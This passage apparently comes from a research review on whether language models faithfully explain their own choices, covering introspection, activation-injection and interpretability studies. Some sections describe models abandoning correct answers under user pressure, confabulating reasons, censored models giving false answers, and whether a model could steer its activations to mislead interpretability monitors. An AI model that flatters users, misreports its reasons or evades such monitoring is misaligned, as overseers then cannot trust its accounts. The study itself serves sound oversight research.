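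None of the conditions directly tests whether a model remembers its reason. Wu removed the reasoning models' chains of thought, so DeepSeek-R1 could no longer consult its real reasons if they were in that text. A better test would misstate the reason but not the choice, for instance by telling a model that it had preferred B for its politeness when it had cited B's practical advice. If the first answer contained only a label, the model would have no written argument to rely on when correcting the user. It could still guess well by rereading the replies, so researchers would have to compare its corrections with those of a different model given the same transcript.

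Researchers have also altered a model's activations to make it claim that it had chosen a word it did not choose.

### Disputing the answer

In another condition, Wu's user described the model's choice correctly but disagreed with it, saying that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of abandoning the choice was 91.4%. This excludes two models for which a coding error had mixed the two kinds of challenge. Models that almost always corrected a false account of their choice usually abandoned the same choice when the user objected to it. They could evidently tell from the transcript what they had chosen, so a failure to find it there does not explain why they abandoned it.

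A preference between two chatbot replies is partly a matter of taste, so a model might reasonably defer to the person it is supposed to please. That reason for deferring does not apply to factual questions, such as the length of a planet's day.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models questions with correct answers, such as which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told the models what another language model had answered and how accurate it was. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. In half of the conditions, they replaced the first model's own answer with "xx" to measure how much seeing it mattered.

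The table gives the share of trials in which Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer:

| Condition | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds of advice, with the earlier answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma much less likely to change it, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from a different model. Simple copying does not explain the effect, because in a separate task about even numbers, the model changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of trials when the researchers had replaced its answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when the answer was its own.

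At the same time, Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time chooses the other option. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives its new confidence as

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

If Gemma is 80% confident in an answer and receives opposing advice, the formula requires its confidence to fall by 17 points, and it should keep its answer. With the earlier answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the formula requires. A fall of that size would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. After supporting advice, its confidence moved only about 1.1 times as far as the formula requires.

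GPT-4o showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers could not obtain the probabilities needed to measure how it weighed advice. All of these models are now well behind the most capable ones, so the figures may not apply to current models.

The results from Kumaran and colleagues show what a faithful explanation would have to include, although the researchers did not ask the models to explain themselves. If Gemma kept its answer and said it was confident about the latitude, that could be true but incomplete, because part of its confidence came from seeing the answer labelled as its own. If it switched and said the adviser was more accurate, it would leave out that it had overreacted to being contradicted.

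These habits also make it hard to repeat Haidt's experiment on a model. If a model drops its answer after someone refutes its reason, the answer may have depended on that reason, or the model may just have been responding to criticism. One control would be to refute a reason the model never gave. If the model drops its answer just as often, its changes of answer are weak evidence that the answer depended on the reason it did give.

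### Choices that did not exist until someone asked

In the experiments described so far, each choice was recorded before anyone asked about it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines cases where there was no such record. Shkolnikov defines deferred commitment as the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or of a reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason already existed.

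He demonstrates it with a guessing game. The user shows a model ten numbered options and tells it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later the user asks what it chose, and the model names an option. The user would naturally assume that the model picked that option at the start and has now revealed it.

However, every run of the game contains the same text up to "DONE", and the same network processing the same text ends up in the same state. If one run later produces "3" and another "7", the difference must have arisen after "DONE", when the software drew the words of the final answer at random. In the two open models that Shkolnikov tested, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the answers were spread across the ten options. Asking at different points in one game could produce 3, then 7, then 1, because the model had no fixed number to report.

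When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could stick to a secret choice once the conversation contained it. They also stuck to choices they had made openly. When the researcher let a model name an option and left the answer in the conversation, the model's later preference matched that option in about 99% of cases.

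The model's explanations also matched whichever option the random draw had produced. As a control, Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, and the models repeated that reason. They could therefore report a reason that was in the text, but they made one up to fit the choice when there was none.

The argument about identical states follows from how these networks work, so it does not depend on the size of the experiment. It rules out only a choice that differed from one run to the next. The model could still have leaned towards certain numbers before anyone asked, as Shkolnikov accepts. A model that writes a private chain of thought could also record a number there and keep to it while that text remained available.

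In the Jupiter conversation, the model had already chosen "Mercury" when the user asked why, but there may have been no reason for the choice. Suppose that, after the user's objection, the network gave Mercury a probability of 60% and Jupiter 40%. The objection would explain why Mercury had become likely, but only the random draw would explain why the model wrote Mercury this time. If the draw had produced Jupiter, the model might have explained just as confidently why it had kept its original answer.

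### Naming a bias and acting on it

Some explanations identify a plausible cause, particularly when the user has just revealed the correct answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models that diagnose their own errors well also make fewer of them. Lee, an independent researcher, gave six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each one to its writer: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old had written the most formal and cautious answer, and the 45-year-old had written about season tickets for ice hockey. After most sessions, Lee revealed who had written each answer and asked the model to explain its choices.

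| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes or stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The first two columns show results from sessions that gave no background about the texts, where random guessing would get a third of the matches right. DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the older writers in 90% of these sessions. It also mentioned stereotyping far more often than any other model, for example by acknowledging that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. Lee concludes that the model most fluent in describing the bias was also the most influenced by it.

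The number of errors does not explain why DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes more often, because GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 made nearly as many errors and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. A habit of apologising might explain the difference. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and none of the other models did this.

The study also does not show that the explanations were false. DeepSeek V4 may well have relied on stereotypes, and it could have worked this out from the correct answers, as any reader could. Its explanation would then be right about the cause but would come from self-inference. Because the sessions were separate, the model had no chance to apply what it had said.

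Another condition comes closer to testing whether the insight would help. Lee added a sentence before the task asking the model to consider that writers adapt their style to their audience, as a student might for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek V4's went from 23% to 18%, a change within the range of chance, so the warning had no detectable effect on DeepSeek V4, although it readily diagnosed the same mistake afterwards.

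All of this evidence comes from three texts about one topic, chosen because they defy expectations, with no human comparison. Lee counted occurrences of a word stem and did not have people assess the explanations. The results show that fluent self-criticism can occur without good judgement, but not how often this happens.

### Whether a stated reason binds the model

If a reason guides a model's decisions, it should also apply to the next similar case. Suppose that the model, when challenged about Jupiter, says that it changes a correct answer only if the user offers an argument. A user then disputes a correct answer about tax law without offering one. The model might keep its answer, as its principle requires. It might change its answer and revise the principle to include insistence as something it responds to. Or it might change its answer and give an unrelated reason, in which case the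 first reason probably described neither its behaviour nor any rule that it was trying to follow.

The available studies of moral reasoning address this question only indirectly. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the moral explanations of 13 models with the actions they choose. It grades the explanations on a six-stage scale that runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. All 13 mostly gave explanations from the top two stages, but some gave these explanations for choices typical of much lower stages. Their explanations also stayed at almost the same stage across dilemmas, varying less than people's do.

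Readers could mistake this consistency of style for commitment to a principle. A model that talks about human dignity in every dilemma may still decide two parallel cases in opposite ways, as GPT-5.2 did in the driverless car dilemma.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two related findings. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues found gaps between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgements of concrete cases. In 2022, Simmons found that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If the justification changes with the person asking, it is probably not the rule that produced the judgement, although the judgement might change too.

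None of these findings shows what happens after a model has been challenged and has given a reason. There is some evidence that people's rationalisations can influence their later choices, even though they did not cause the choices they were meant to explain. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people may come to like an option more after being led to believe that they chose it.

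The same could happen within a conversation with a language model. Once the model has written a reason, that reason is part of the text from which it computes its next answer, and both Kumaran and colleagues' results and the guessing game suggest that models tend to stick to what they have visibly chosen. Consistent behaviour later in the same conversation is therefore weak evidence that the reason was true when the model first gave it. A new conversation is a better test, because the model must decide the parallel case without seeing its earlier explanation. If it still follows the stated principle, and more closely than other models do, the principle is more likely to describe something that was already guiding it.

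## Evidence from inside the network

Tests that compare a model's words with its behaviour can show that a stated reason is wrong, but when the reason is right, they usually can't show whether the model reported the cause or reached a true statement some other way. Researchers with access to the activations and weights can investigate this more directly by finding which parts of the network produced the behaviour and which produced the explanation, then checking whether they overlap.

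A language model's explanation of how it did a sum can differ from the computation it performed. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel. One estimated the total, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

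This error would be hard to catch from outside the network. Carrying the one does give 95, so the explanation works as a justification, and changing either number changes the answer whichever method the model uses. The explanation is also partly right, since both methods get the last digit from the 6 and the 9. The rest probably came from the many descriptions of arithmetic that people have written.

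Circuit tracing replaces parts of the network with a separately trained approximation. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that its findings may therefore not exactly match the model's own computation.

### Inserting a concept into the activations

To show that a report depends on an internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. He set four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

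- Accuracy: the model's description of its internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on that state. A model that calls itself a language model because training taught it to say so is accurate, but its statement is not grounded.
- Internality: the influence runs through the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that notices it keeps mentioning bread, and concludes that bread is on its mind, does not meet this criterion.
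- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about the state before it reports it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word, it may only have followed an impulse.

To obtain a pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He then added the resulting vector v to the activations h at one layer:

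h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A push towards bread might make any model talk about bread, but it has no obvious connection with the idea of having been injected. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

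Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions where the right answer was no. However, the model needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspective awareness.

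Even a successful report may be partly invented. In one example, Opus 4.1 detected a pattern that Lindsey had derived from text in capital letters, linked it to shouting, and called it "overly intense". The experiment supports the first two claims, but the intensity may be an embellishment. Lindsey also accepts that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

#### Making a model accept a planted word

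Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a user asking "why did you say that?" He showed models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced their answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether they had meant to say it, they usually replied that it was an accident.

Next, he injected the bread vector into the model's activations before the planted word. Opus 4.1 now often said it had meant to say "bread", and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Injecting the vector later, while the model was reading the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. The model was evidently using activations from before the planted word to judge whether the word was its own.

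This is some of the best evidence that models consult their stored activations when they answer questions about earlier behaviour. The text of the conversation was the same with or without the injection, so the text could not have caused the model to change its answer. But the model may not have consulted an intention. The injection could have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that "bread" looked like a sensible reply when the model reconsidered it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which makes it less likely that the injection changed how the model read the sentence.

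The same experiment also produced a clear rationalisation. The model's claim of ownership depended on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was false, because "bread" was in those activations only because a researcher had put it there. A model may therefore be able to detect that it was inclined to say something without being able to identify why. The planted-word effect was strongest at a lower layer than the detection of injected thoughts, which Lindsey takes to suggest that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect themselves.

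### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials (30 for one and 50 for the other). Both detected injections far more often than they could name the concept.

| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
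|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

Qwen's two rates come from different layers, so they do not mean that it could name a quarter of the injections it detected. If a model had partial access to the injected concept, some of its wrong guesses should be related to that concept, such as "flour" for bread. Instead, the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then fill in the content with what seems plausible.

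To test whether detection and naming can be separated, they changed the model's previous turn from "Ok." to the concept word itself, such as "Bread." This improved naming more than detection at every layer. At layer 35, for example, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The visible word helped the models guess the concept, but it did not lead them to claim an injection when there had been none.

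The detection rates need some caution because the injection seems to have pushed Qwen to say yes to this type of question. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. Even at a layer where this was less of a problem, one strength of injection led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so it seems to detect some injections despite the bias.

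Detecting an influence without identifying it would be of little use to someone who wants a reason. In the Jupiter conversation, the model would be able to tell that something had pushed it towards Mercury, but would have to guess whether this was the user's confidence, the remark about size or a general habit of agreeing. It would probably guess a common reason, which might be right in a case as typical as this.

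### Whether the reports are about internal states at all

Singh and colleagues question both the injection experiments and two studies in which models appear to read their own activations. In these studies, researchers sort sentences into two or three groups by the activations each one produces in the model. They then show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. Success looks like introspection because the labels come from the model's internal states.

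But a label derived from activations may also be predictable from the text. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input representations before any layer of the network had processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. In one task, the labels described whether a model relied more on what it had learned or on a false statement in the prompt. Classifiers given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the labels for Gemma 3 27B with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model itself. In another task, the researchers scrambled the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

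Injection experiments avoid this problem, since the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that a model could succeed by noticing that something is odd, without representing anything about its own activations. They therefore added a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected injections well above chance, often called this an injection too. When they offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama scored close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

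This shows that the models could not identify the source of the disturbance, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what influenced an answer. The result is weaker evidence that they were not introspecting. Telling a model that it is obsessed with bread presumably changes its internal state, and a model that reports the change may be right about the state but wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could make this mistake. They claim that success at detecting injections cannot establish that a monitor exists, and they think models could probably be trained to tell the two conditions apart.

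Zou and colleagues made it harder for a model to pass the test just by detecting that something was unusual. Their prompt contained ten labelled words, and they injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Three small open models from different families found the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When they replaced one of the words with the concept's name and injected nothing, the models rarely picked that position.

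A general sense that something is wrong, or a tendency to say yes, would not be enough for a model to locate an injected concept. However, the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best, and Llama 3.1 8B named a position in about 37% of trials in which nothing had been injected. A model that knows where a disturbance occurred may also still not know how it affected an answer.

### How a detection becomes a report

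*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that injection reports in Gemma 3 27B come from a two-stage process, which is more complex than researchers would expect if the reports came from a simple push towards "yes". In the layers just above the injection, a very large number of features (patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of content) each react to disturbances in one direction. The paper calls these evidence carriers. Gate features in higher layers make the model answer "no" by default. When the evidence carriers suppress the gates, the model can say that it detected something.

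The researchers tested this by resetting the gates to the values they have when there is no injection. The injected concept was still present in the network, but the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers also measured how often the model named the concept when they began its answer with a claim of detection. Resetting the gates reduced that rate less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate.

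Training has a large effect on whether a model reports what it detects. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which is available at every stage of training, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training also seems to suppress this ability. Models learn to refuse certain requests, and many learn to deny having thoughts. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal from Gemma raised its detection rate at a weaker injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

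Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of similar suppression. When their models denied an injection, the middle layers had often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in control trials, before the last layers reversed this. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that the influence left no trace in the network.

Researchers disagree about which components models use to detect and locate injections. Zou and colleagues found that 32 attention heads (the units that carry information from one token to another) helped determine whether a model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which one. When they redirected these later heads to a different word, the models most often named that word instead, though Gemma 3 12B did so less reliably. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma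 3 27B, and Rivera and Africa, in *Steering Awareness* (2025), found no small group of necessary heads in a Gemma 2 model that they had trained to detect injections. The tasks differ enough to explain the disagreement, since pointing to one of ten words requires the model to fetch information from a particular place, which is what attention heads do.

All of this evidence concerns states that researchers created by injecting vectors into the model. Models never encounter such injections in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. Nobody has shown that it operates when a user's objection changes the model's answer.

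### Whether a choice and its explanation share a mechanism

Atkinson and colleagues studied preferences that had a normal role in the model's decisions, using the same kind of task as the experiments with Macbeth and the condos. Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it learned to report accurately, so they could compare an early version of the model whose reports were poor with a late version whose reports were good.

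#### Removing and freezing layers

Ablation means removing part of a network to see what the model can no longer do. The researchers had trained a LoRA adapter in each of the model's 64 layers. They removed the adapters progressively, once from the bottom layer up and once from the top down, and measured how well the model's choices and reports still matched the target preferences. The effects appeared five or six layers lower in the late version than in the early version, so the preferences seemed to have moved to lower layers during training.

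This would explain the better reports. If a preference first appears near the network's last layers, the model can still use it to pick A or B, but there may be too few layers left for the model to describe it.

Atkinson and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling where a model could store its preferences. When they trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, it reported its preferences poorly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports were much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, the reports were unrelated to the model's choices or even negatively correlated with them. The number of layers trained can't explain this difference, so where the preference is stored probably matters.

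#### Attribution patching

The researchers then tested whether the same added weights produced both the choices and the reports. They trained small adapters on top of the early and late versions, each adapter for one new character, and kept 32 matched pairs. Both adapters in a pair produced choices that correlated at least .9 with the character's preferences. Reports from the late version correlated above .9 with the model's choices, while reports from the early version correlated below .3.

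The most direct way to measure the importance of each part of an adapter would be to switch it off and rerun the model, but with thousands of parts this would take too long. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would alter the result. It works as follows:

1. Turn the adapter up from off to full strength in several steps (here, seven).
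2. At each step, measure how far the model's predictions still are from those it makes with the adapter at full strength. Call this gap L.
3. For each output δ of the adapter, multiply its size by the gradient, ∂L/∂δ, and average over the steps. This gives the output's attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to closing the gap.
4. Do this once with prompts that ask for a choice and once with prompts that ask for a report, and compare the two lists of scores.

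The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

For example, suppose an adapter has three outputs, whose scores for choosing are 3, 4 and 0. If its scores for reporting are 4, 3 and 0, the cosine similarity is (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If they are 0, 0 and 5, the similarity is zero, because the model chooses with one part of the adapter and reports with another. We would expect this second result from causal bypassing, in which training teaches a model a behaviour and a matching description separately.

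The real adapters had an average similarity of 0.34 when the reports were accurate and 0.08 when they were not, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In both groups, the parts that mattered most for reporting were concentrated around layer 38. The parts that mattered most for choosing were also concentrated around layer 38 in the accurate group, but around layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

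Attribution scores are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with an intervention. They switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Recovering the same share of that effect took 8 to 12 times as many matrices in the inaccurate adapters as in the accurate ones.

#### What the test can establish

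The finding that the same weights contribute to a model's choices and its reports is better evidence against bypassing than any comparison of the two. Earlier steering experiments had shown that a single vector can change both what a model chooses and how it describes itself, but they did not compare accurate with inaccurate reports.

The test also works without anyone reading the model's report, which Atkinson and colleagues consider its main advantage. It could in principle apply to a claim that nobody can check against behaviour. But because nobody reads the report, the test cannot show that its wording is right. A model could draw on the correct stored preference and still exaggerate it, so researchers would also need a test that compares what the model says with what it does.

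Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences were simple weighted sums of five attributes, that the method examines adapters rather than whole models, and that they ran the attribution test on only one model family. The test can distinguish the two groups of adapters but cannot reliably classify individual adapters, because the groups' scores overlap. They regard high similarity as sufficient evidence of faithfulness, but they do not regard low similarity as strong evidence against it. An accurate adapter with a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated mechanism.

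Every accurate adapter was attached to the late version of the model and every inaccurate one to the early version, and these versions may differ in other ways that affect the scores. Within the early version alone, where the model described some of its 100 characters better than others, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only .197, with a confidence interval that starts just above zero. So users can't yet rely on the method to decide whether to believe a particular report.

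Applying this method to the Jupiter conversation would be even harder. Researchers could train an adapter that makes a model defer to objections, then test whether the statement "I tend to defer to users" relies on the same weights. But an ordinary habit of deferring has no adapter to isolate it, and its causes may be spread over the whole network.

### Translating activations into words

Researchers can try to read a model's reason from its activations instead of asking the model for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model to do this. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short text about it, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original,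 so the text has to carry as much of the activation's information as possible.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Before this joint training, the researchers train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

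In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The readout at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the model was planning this rhyme, the researchers edited the readout, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two activations and added it to the model's own activation. When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

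Readouts can also suggest causes that nobody had thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 had a tacit disposition to sometimes answer English prompts in Russian or another language. The readouts indicated that the model had inferred from very little evidence that the user was a native speaker of that language. This helped the researchers trace the disposition to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

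A similar readout from the Jupiter conversation, taken just before the model wrote "Mercury", might include the user's confidence or the remark about the smallest planet. Researchers could then edit out one of these and see whether the model stuck with Jupiter. If it did, an explanation that named the same influence would be both plausible and supported by evidence from inside the network.

#### Why readouts need checking too

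A readout is also written by a language model, so it can be as fluent and as wrong as the explanation it is meant to check. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readouts often contain invented details. For example, if a text mentions a historical dynasty, the readout may name a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the readouts of several neighbouring tokens.

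We can spot an invented king by checking the text, but an invented motive is harder to detect. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, so it presumably has the same general theories about chatbots. Given an activation from a conversation in which a user objects, it might write that the model wants to please the user, simply because people usually write that about such conversations. The reconstruction score might not reveal this, since even the best autoencoders leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

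It can also be a mistake to reject a readout because it seems implausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a readout that describes a baking recipe as being about dogs. The readout is probably wrong, but the post doesn't call it false because the network's computation might have involved dogs in some way. Since plausibility is an unreliable guide to whether a readout is accurate, readouts are most useful as hypotheses to test with interventions.

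A model that could adjust its activations at will might also mislead these tools. Lindsey found that models represent a word more strongly when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence. In a stricter test, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had four open models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and try to maximise a score without being told what it measured, which was, for instance, how positive their internal representation of the sentence was. In one set of results, the representations became more positive over time even when the scores rewarded negativity or were random. Across the experiments, any control the models had was small and inconsistent. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about much more capable models or models trained against such a tool.

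### Which internal states a model is able to report

Whether a model can give its real reason may depend on where in the network the reason is. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) address this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study of Claude. The term "global workspace" refers to a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing is automatic and only a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

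The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens to find the corresponding part of a language model. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's effect on what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them. The researchers call this set of representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who developed the theory, places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

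The J-space patterns are smaller than other representations, but Anthropic reports that they play a causal role in tasks that require flexible thinking. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly do not depend on the J-space.

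This suggests why a model might explain some of its behaviour well and other behaviour badly. If it weighed the user's objection in the J-space before it switched to Mercury, the objection would be in a form it could report. If it switched through a habit that works more like grammar, it might have nothing to report and would have to infer a reason from the conversation. Davies expected tacit knowledge to be cut off from the rest of the system in a similar way. The two parallel computations in the addition example could be cut off like this too, though that would need testing.

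The lens could therefore help check a stated reason by showing whether the relevant concept was available to the model when it made its choice. But finding "smallest planet" in the J-space would not be enough, because the user had just used those words, and a concept can be ready to say without affecting the decision. Researchers would also have to suppress that concept alone and see whether the model still abandoned Jupiter.

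## Methods for drawing out dispositions a model does not volunteer

Most of the tests so far check a stated reason or a suspected tendency. Often an investigator has neither, because the model has never mentioned the disposition and nobody has thought to ask about it. Psychologists met a similar problem with human experts, such as nurses and fire commanders, who judge situations well but, when describing their work, leave out much of what guides their judgment.

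### Lessons from interviewing experts

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who did the best-known work on thinking aloud in the 1980s, argued that people can report what is on their minds while they solve a problem, as long as they say it at once and nobody asks them to justify it. This avoids the forgetting and tidying up that affect later accounts. It doesn't help with steps that have become automatic through practice, because people no longer attend to them. The counterpart for a language model is its chain of thought, which can also leave out causes of the answer, as it did in the hint experiments.

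Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method, partly from interviews with fire commanders. Experts tend to answer general questions with textbook rules, so the interviewer asks about one difficult incident, reconstructs the order of events, and then returns to each decision to ask what the expert noticed and what might have changed the outcome. An investigator can go through the Jupiter conversation with a model turn by turn in the same way. The investigator can also rerun it with a different objection to see whether the outcome changes, whereas Klein's interviewers had to rely on the expert's guess. But reviewing past cases may not give a model any special insight into its own behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, other models predicted a model's behaviour from its record at least as well as the model itself did.

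Sorting and comparing cases helps experts who can draw a distinction but have no word for it. In a technique that the psychologist George Kelly published in 1955, the interviewer presents three cases and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. Researchers do something similar when they have a model make many choices and then work out from those choices which attributes it weighs, as Plunkett and colleagues did with the condos. The researchers name the pattern, so the model doesn't have to describe anything.

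All three methods assume that the expert wants to help, which is not a safe assumption about a model.

### Two reasons for silence

A model may fail to mention a disposition because it cannot put the disposition into words, or because training has taught it not to mention it. In the first case, more questioning will produce only guesses, so investigators have to study the model's behaviour or activations. In the second, the model may already be able to describe the disposition accurately, and investigators have to get it to do so instead of denying the disposition.

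Some Chinese models already withhold information because of their training, so researchers can study this behaviour without having to create it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they evidently had the knowledge. They became more truthful when the researchers prompted them without the usual chat format, showed them examples of truthful answers, or trained them to be honest on unrelated subjects. None of these methods eliminated the false answers.

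Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, and the models did almost as well as an uncensored model. This is encouraging, but the models were concealing facts, which they had presumably learned from text that stated them. A model that habitually gives way to objections may never have learned a description of that habit that it could conceal.

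### Audits with a known answer

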